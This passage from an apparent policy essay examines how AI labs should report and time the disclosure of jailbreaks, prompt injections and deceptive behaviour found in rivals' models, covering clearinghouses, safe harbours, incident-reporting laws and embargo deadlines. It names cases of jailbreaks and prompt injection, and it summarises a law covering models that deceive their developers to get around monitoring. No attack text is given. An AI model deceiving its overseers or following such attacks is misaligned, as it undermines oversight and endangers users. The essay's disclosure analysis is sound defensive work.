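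Nvidia and the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that promotes open security tools, drafted the Shared AI Findings Exchange in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. It proposes methods for reporting incidents confidentially, analysing them together and disclosing vulnerabilities (Mboizi, 2026, *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*). These methods would have been useful in the Irregular case, where the companies couldn't agree on how many test scenarios had gone wrong. But the proposal is a draft for comment, and companies are free to ignore it.

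US federal initiatives have also called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which Anthropic has promised to join. Carnegie Mellon University expects that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC will be able to send reports to it. But Anthropic described it as a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, so it may not accept a report of a jailbreak or a deceptive model.

### An independent clearinghouse, and its dangers

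Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check who was submitting each report, grade the jailbreak against a public standard, and tell every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would pay the finder a reward and help them publish. It would also publish how long each developer took to fix its models. A competitor would benefit mainly because someone else would judge the severity and send the warnings.

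Thieves could steal a whole collection of working jailbreaks from a central store, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that such a store would attract attackers. Such collections already exist. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, advertised that it already had 11 jailbreaks of Fable 5 when Amazon's became news. That number is 0DIN's own, and its page doesn't show how serious the jailbreaks were.

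A central copy adds only a little to the risk that any single jailbreak is stolen when several developers already have the prompt. Suppose six developers need it to fix their models, and each has an independent 2% chance of having it stolen. The chance of at least one theft is already about 11% (1 − 0.98⁶). A seventh copy at the clearinghouse, with the same chance of theft, raises this to about 13%. The greater risk is that one break-in at the clearinghouse could expose every unfixed jailbreak it holds, across all companies' models. The clearinghouse should therefore encrypt each report separately, keep the prompts off ordinary staff computers, and delete its working copy once the developers have fixed the flaw and nobody needs the copy as evidence.

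Grading could also make the clearinghouse slow. It would need biologists to judge a biology jailbreak and security experts to judge a hacking one, and it would receive many worthless reports. Anthropic already reserves the right to close unverified reports written by AI in its public bounty program. The clearinghouse could forward any plausible, serious report within a day and label it unconfirmed. Developers would get more false alarms, but they could start testing before the experts had finished grading.

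Funding is a harder problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the participating labs fund the rewards. A lab that disliked its published record could threaten to leave, and the clearinghouse might then grade its flaws too gently. Fixed contributions, paid several years in advance, would reduce that pressure. Government funding may make foreign developers wary. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors CERT/CC's advisories, and a Chinese developer might reasonably wonder how an American-funded body would treat a serious flaw in its model.

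Telling governments at the same time as developers could also discourage reports from labs that fear another recall like Fable 5's. The clearinghouse should publish its rule for when it tells governments about a flaw, and give officials the developer's reply along with the finding. It can't force anyone to fix a flaw, so its main source of pressure would be publishing how long repairs take.

### What the contracts allow

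A lab may break a rival's terms of service just by looking for flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers violates developers' usage policies. Anthropic also bans using Claude to improve competing products. If OpenAI found a jailbreak in Claude, reported it, and then fixed the same weakness in GPT, the public would be safer, but OpenAI would arguably have used Claude to improve a competing product. There seems to be no public case of a lab suing a rival for a good-faith flaw report, though the possibility may be enough to worry a lab's lawyers.

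A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policies. But its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", and its public bounty excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic asks people to report jailbreaks by email but doesn't clearly promise not to sue them over the testing involved. Even where the promise applies, it doesn't prevent Anthropic from closing a tester's account.

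Anthropic will generally presume good faith from people who test its systems for the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. A rival that found a jailbreak while comparing products had another purpose too, so the presumption may not cover it. Finders also may not disclose a vulnerability to any third party until Anthropic gives written permission, which could delay a warning to deployers or a government. However, Anthropic promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other companies' services, a valuable exception that the biology bounty ought to include.

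Developers could solve most of this by promising competitors a short safe harbour. It should cover good-faith tests of how a model behaves, even when the tester works for a rival or found the flaw while doing something else. It should let the rival use the finding to repair its own safeguards, but not to train a copy of the developer's model. Until developers make this promise, a lab that plans extensive testing should ask for written permission, as Google's researchers did before they extracted parameters from OpenAI's models.

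A developer's promise cannot protect a finder from criminal law. In many places, possessing sexual images of children is a crime, even if an AI model made them and the finder saved them only as evidence. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems explain what to do in this case. FLARE-AI does not accept the material and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities.

### Fear of a written record

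Fear of liability may have helped end the talks between OpenAI and Anthropic, and it could also explain why some people who report flaws get no reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". But reports might also go unanswered because safety teams are overworked.

Ignoring a report is a poor defence, because a court could still learn that the company was warned and did nothing. The finder has a dated copy, and an automated reply may be enough to show that the message arrived. A company that tested the reported jailbreak and recorded a sensible reason for its decision would be in a better position. Legislators could encourage companies to investigate by barring plaintiffs from using the fact that a company investigated promptly as evidence of fault, while still letting them sue a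 company that ignored the danger.

### Whether the law requires a report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law counts four kinds of event:

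- Somebody gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, such as mass deaths from an AI-assisted weapon, results in actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

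A rival's report of a jailbreak would not normally trigger this duty, because it describes potential harm rather than harm that has happened. A report of deception comes closer, but a model that lies to its user hasn't necessarily deceived its developer, and most rivals find such behaviour in tests designed to provoke it. The duty would arise if the rival's report led the developer to discover a qualifying incident, such as a deadly attack in which someone had already used the jailbreak.

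New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. This duty too covers incidents, so a rival's description of a weakness shouldn't trigger it by itself. The short deadline is still a reason for the finder to state at the top of its report whether it has evidence of real harm. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents.

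None of these three laws requires a lab to report a flaw it finds in a competitor's model. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, so an employee of the lab that found the flaw could report it voluntarily if it met the law's definition. A general duty to report would make it harder for labs to keep useful jailbreaks to themselves. But because the duty would apply only to labs that had found a flaw, they could avoid it most easily by no longer testing other companies' models.

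## How long to wait before publishing

None of those laws specifies how long a lab should wait before publishing a flaw in a rival's model. Finders have set their own embargoes, which have run from a few days to about three months. The table shows the number of days from the first private notice to publication, where the finder recorded it.

| Case | Kind of flaw | Days | State of the fix at publication | Who else knew |
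|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's training data, 2023 | Leak | 90 | Prompt blocked in ChatGPT but not in a copy on Azure | Makers of other models; the prompt was already online |
| OpenAI's last layer, 2024 | Leak | About 90 | Google and OpenAI had restricted their APIs | Other API providers; a second team that found it independently |
| Whole books, 2025 | Leak | At least 90 | Still worked on some systems | Nobody recorded beyond the four developers |
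| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Jailbreak | Not stated | None reported | Four developers |
| Many-shot jailbreaking, 2024 | Jailbreak | Not stated | Anthropic had protected its own systems | Academics and competitors |
| Skeleton Key, 2024 | Jailbreak | At most 86 | Microsoft had protected its own products | Affected vendors; a conference audience, briefly |
| CERT/CC's two jailbreaks, 2025 | Jailbreak | 17 to 50 | Some vendors had changed their services | The finders and the vendors |
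| UK AISI's automated attack, 2026 | Jailbreak | Not stated | Both developers had specific defences | A researcher who reproduced it |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Jailbreak | About 1, ended by the government's order | None; Anthropic withdrew the model | US officials and reportedly other companies |
| Comet, July 2025 | Prompt injection | 26 | Seemed complete but wasn't | Nobody recorded |
| Comet, October 2025 | Prompt injection | 20 | None recorded | Nobody recorded |
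| Opera Neon, 2025 | Prompt injection | 17 | Complete, and Brave had checked it | Nobody recorded |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange, 2025 | Deception and misuse | Not stated, but under 90 | Newer models on sale | Nobody recorded |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Trigger words | No notice recorded | None | Newspaper readers knew part of it |
| Irregular's tests, 2026 | Attacks on real systems | 3 for Anthropic, about 50 for Google | Anthropic had warned at least two of three victims | Irregular and the other developers |

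The three embargoes of about 90 days come from overlapping groups of researchers, so they reflect those researchers' habits more than the time AI companies need to fix a flaw. The length of an embargo also doesn't reliably show whether the flaw has been fixed. Opera fixed its flaw within hours of its staff seeing the report, but 90 days weren't enough for the companies in the book study.

Dates would be most useful for the jailbreak disclosures, but three of the six don't give the length of notice. The table also leaves out flaws that somebody reported but never published. None of the accounts records criminals using the flaw during or after the embargo, so the cases can't show which finders waited too long or not long enough.

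### The deadlines software security uses

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It considers 45 days a tough target for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. But it won't wait indefinitely for a fix, because finders who see no prospect of publication often feel they have to publish the flaw themselves. It publishes sooner if the threat is especially serious or attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Retraining a model is probably the nearest AI equivalent to such a fix.

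Google's Project Zero has a *90+30 policy*, which gives the vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor does so, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so it publishes on day 77 if the patch comes out on day 47. Willis (2021) introduced the extra 30 days to give users time to install the patch. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes on day 90, unless the vendor can finish within a 14-day grace period. When attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor has 7 days, with a possible 3 more.

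Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so the finder could instead use the extra 30 days to test variations of the attack against the fix. Brave published a week after its one successful test of Comet's fix, and then found that the fix was incomplete.

Since July 2025 Project Zero has also announced each report of a flaw within about a week of making it. Willis (2025) explains that after one company releases a patch, a second company may take a long time to build it into the product people use. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. AI deployers are often in the second company's position, and would know from a notice like this to expect a fix. The notice would give attackers little help, since nobody believes that any model is free of jailbreaks. But a running list of a competitor's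 unfixed flaws would also promote the lab's own models, so a lab that keeps one should list the flaws in its own models on the same page.

VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026, allows 120 days before publication. VulnCheck, a security firm, may also give its customers the details earlier so that they can protect themselves. An AI lab shouldn't copy that exception, because it could win more customers by warning its own first about a rival's flaw.

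Other policies, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, have no fixed limit. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors set the publication date, according to Project Zero (2019, since updated). Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor that decides when to release a patch and a public body, such as CERT/CC, that decides how long to wait before publishing the flaw. Left alone, the vendor usually takes longer to release the patch than is best for society.

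Suppose, with invented figures, that finishing a patch one day sooner would cost the vendor $10,000 in overtime and prevent $30,000 of harm, of which $5,000 would fall on the vendor. The vendor won't pay for the overtime, although doing so would make everyone together $20,000 better off. The public body can change that decision by shortening the protected period, because publication would bring more attacks and angrier customers. Arora and colleagues also found that a longer protected period doesn't always produce a better patch.

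The threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. Project Zero's record comes fairly close to that. Between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025, it closed 1,927 reports that had a 90-day deadline:

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed in the 14-day grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |

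Project Zero reports that 96.9% of flaws were fixed under deadline, which is true only if the deadline includes the grace period. The 238 late fixes suggest that many vendors work towards the last permitted day. The team also reports that one vendor became 40% faster at responding over seven years, and that another doubled how often it releases security updates.

These figures support Schneier's view that companies need pressure, but they don't isolate the effect of the deadline. Software companies had other reasons to improve their security in those years, and Google is judging its own policy. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without deadlines. Part of the gain may therefore have come from vendors handling other finders' reports later, and it would shrink if everyone set deadlines.

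One of Project Zero's arguments doesn't carry over to jailbreaks. The team says that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers, because each is usually only one part of a working attack and the rest takes a lot of skill. But a jailbreak prompt may be the whole attack. A lab that follows Project Zero in publishing on day 90 even if the flaw isn't fixed shouldn't automatically publish the technical details too.

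### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Secrecy protects people only while attackers don't know about the flaw. According to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), the economic value of a report depends partly on how likely an attacker was to find the flaw before the developer found and patched it. The two best-known estimates of that likelihood differ widely.

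*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 serious flaws in four pieces of software and found that at least two parties had separately reported 340 of them (12.7%) to the developer. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library, but OpenSSL's records are unreliable. For example, two teams found its Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, and OpenSSL credited only one.

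Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits that a private research group had collected over 14 years, most of them for flaws the public still didn't know about. They measured what share of the flaws in the group's collection other people found and made public. The median was 0.87% within 90 days and 5.76% within a year. Over the whole 14 years, it was 40%.

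At three months, Herr and colleagues' figures are 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, or roughly 11 and 23 times Ablon and Bogart's. Most of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. Ablon and Bogart's flaws came from specialists who wanted to break into systems and had good reason to look where others didn't. Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported to the developer, many by people who hoped for a bounty and used similar automated tools. Easy flaws tend to get more duplicate reports. Bugcrowd, a bounty company, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next category down.

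Both studies also miss rediscoveries by attackers who keep quiet. A criminal who finds a Chrome flaw doesn't file a duplicate report, and a second secret collection wouldn't have shown up in Ablon and Bogart's data. Herr and colleagues also could count duplicates only until the patch came out, so developers who patch quickly seem to have fewer duplicates. The true rates are probably higher than either study's estimate, though nobody knows by how much.

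More than 60% of the duplicates in Chrome and Android arrived within the first month, which weakens the case for a long embargo even when the overall rate of rediscovery is low. If the chance of rediscovery were the same every day, the three-month figures would amount to about 0.25% a day for Android, 0.11% for Chrome and 0.01% for the private collection.

There seems to be no comparable estimate for AI models. The rediscovery rate for a jailbreak that needs only clever wording is probably closer to the Android figure or above it, because millions of people can try prompts on the same chatbot. Other people independently found the repetitive ChatGPT prompt and the last-layer leak. UK AISI's automated attack, which is much harder to reproduce, is more like a flaw in the private collection.

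### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab finds a jailbreak in a rival's model. Each day there is a 0.5% chance that attackers find it independently, if they haven't already. Once they have it, they do 20 units of harm a day. If the lab publishes the working prompt before the fix, many more attackers use it and the harm is 100 units a day. A complete fix ends the harm in either case.

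If the prompt stays secret for *T* days and the flaw is unfixed throughout, the expected harm is

20 × Σ (1 − 0.995^*d*), added up over every day *d* from 1 to *T*

The part in brackets is the chance that attackers have found the jailbreak by day *d*. Three versions of the flaw give very different answers:

| Flaw | What the lab does | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks it after 7 days | Publishes the prompt at once | 700 |
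| | Publishes on day 7 | 3 |
| It needs retraining, which takes 60 days under pressure and 180 without | Publishes the prompt on day 30 | 3,044 |
| | Sets a deadline of 60 days | 166 |
| | Sets a deadline of 90 days, all of which the developer uses | 355 |
| | Sets no deadline | 1,234 |
| It is in an open-weight model, counted over one year | Says nothing | 3,959 |
| | Publishes a warning without the prompt on day 7 | 456 |
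| | Publishes the same warning on day 90 | 937 |
| | Publishes the prompt on day 7 | 6,283 |

For the first flaw, the lab should wait a week, plus however long it takes to check that the filter works. Keeping the result secret until day 90 would not prevent any more harm and would stop outsiders from testing the filter.

For the second, the best deadline is the shortest one the developer can meet. The lab won't know exactly how long that is, and a deadline that is too short does far more harm than one that is too long. If retraining takes 90 days and the lab publishes the prompt on day 60, the harm is 3,166 units, compared with 355 under a 90-day deadline. The lab should choose 60 days only if it is at least 94% sure that the developer can finish by then. This is a good reason to adopt Project Zero's grace period, which adds little harm and prevents the worst mistakes, and an even better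 reason to leave the prompt out if the developer misses the deadline.

In the third version, deployers need 30 days to protect themselves after a warning, and a tenth of them never do. Taking a week to contact the developer and the main hosts adds about 20 units of harm compared with an immediate warning, and a 90-day embargo adds about 500. The warning might also encourage attackers to look for the jailbreak, but even if it doubled their daily chance of finding it, a warning on day 7 would result in 625 units of harm, far less than silence would. Publishing the prompt, however, causes more harm than saying nothing.

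The results depend heavily on the rate of rediscovery. At 0.01% a day, roughly the rate for Ablon and Bogart's private collection, letting the developer take 180 days causes 32 units of harm, less than publishing the prompt one day too early. At the Android rate of 0.25% a day, it causes 705 units. People may disagree about the right deadline because they have different kinds of flaw in mind.

### What AI changes

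AI tools make flaws easier to find, so embargoes ought to be shorter. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source software, told a security mailing list that his projects were getting an unending flood of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone could rediscover a flaw found this way, and to stop handling such reports in secret. He also worried that because companies train their models on users' conversations, details of an unpublished flaw might appear in a model's answers to other people.

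Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that the second danger is small because the list's rules limit embargoes to 14 days, much less time than it takes to train a large model. He thought the first danger depends on whether the finder used a small model on a home computer or spent tens of thousands of dollars running a leading one. He also argued that AI had sped up finding flaws more than fixing them, and that dropping the embargo would not help overworked developers, who would have to treat every report as an emergency.

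Dahlman's distinction is useful for jailbreaks too. A finder knows roughly how much money, how many queries and how much expert time its discovery took, and should report this as a guide to how soon others might repeat it. The estimate will go out of date because these amounts keep falling. A long embargo protects hardly anyone if the technique is already easy to find online, as some of those in FAR.AI's tests were.

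Fixes for hosted models can also be fast. Anthropic needed less than three weeks for its new Fable 5 filter, although it had an unusually strong incentive. Project Zero hasn't shortened its 90-day deadline for ordinary software. Its public list shows a deadline of 28 January 2027 for flaws it reported to Apple on 30 October 2026.

Another reason to publish quickly is that models are soon replaced. If a developer replaces its main model every four months and a rival finds a flaw a month after launch, a 90-day embargo would end about when the replacement comes out. Customers would have used the flawed model without a warning until it was replaced, and the developer could dismiss the report as old news. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when Anthropic published its criticisms of earlier OpenAI models.

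If the developer releases a replacement model during the embargo, the finder should run the same test on it and send the developer the result. The original deadline should stand, because otherwise the developer could keep delaying publication by releasing new models.

### A fixed deadline or one set by severity

A fixed deadline is hard to manipulate. The finder doesn't have to negotiate, the developer knows the date from the first day, and outsiders can check whether a lab gave a competitor as long as it gave everyone else. This matters a lot between rivals. When Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's patch in 2015, its best defence was that it had applied its usual deadline. The case also showed that applying a deadline rigidly can be foolish, and Google introduced a grace period the following month.

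A single deadline doesn't suit every flaw. Ninety days is too long for a flaw that a filter can block in a week, and an embargo that waits for a fix to an open-weight model never ends. Setting the deadline by severity is difficult because a severe flaw gives reasons for both a short wait and a long one. A jailbreak that helps people make biological weapons needs the fastest possible fix, which favours a short deadline, but it would also do the most damage if published early, which favours a long one. CERT/CC shortens its schedule for especially serious threats, which is sensible when users can protect themselves once they know about a flaw, but the potential victims of a biological attack can't.

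Rivals will also disagree about severity, just as Anthropic and the administration did over the Fable 5 jailbreak. If a severity score determined the publication date, the developer would argue for whichever score gave it more time, and the finder could inflate the score to publish before its own product launch.

A lab could publish a short list of fixed deadlines before any case arises, based on what kind of fix a flaw needs and whether attackers are already using it, since both are relatively easy to agree on. Thirty days seems reasonable for a flaw in a hosted product that a filter or an ordinary software change can block, and 90 days for one that needs retraining, each with a 14-day grace period if the developer commits to a date. For deceptive behaviour, or a flaw in an open-weight model, a week or two is enough for the developer to check the finding and reply. If attacks have begun,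 Project Zero's seven-day deadline is a good upper limit for warning the public. These numbers are judgements, since nobody has collected enough dated cases to test them.

To get the longer waiting period, the developer may say that a flaw needs retraining when a filter would fix it. The finder can ask the developer to explain in writing why retraining is needed, and publish the explanation with the result. If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw at all, Project Zero publishes the details immediately, on the ground that the vendor has said there is no security problem. That works for a harmless bug, but it would be reckless for a jailbreak that gives real help with a weapon, even if the developer denies that it is a security problem.

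Severity should instead determine how much the lab publishes when the date arrives. If a prompt that gets past a hosted model's safeguards on biological weapons still works after 90 days and the grace period, the lab should tell customers and governments that the model failed and that its developer hasn't fixed it. The lab can keep the prompt itself secret for as long as it works on any model still in use.
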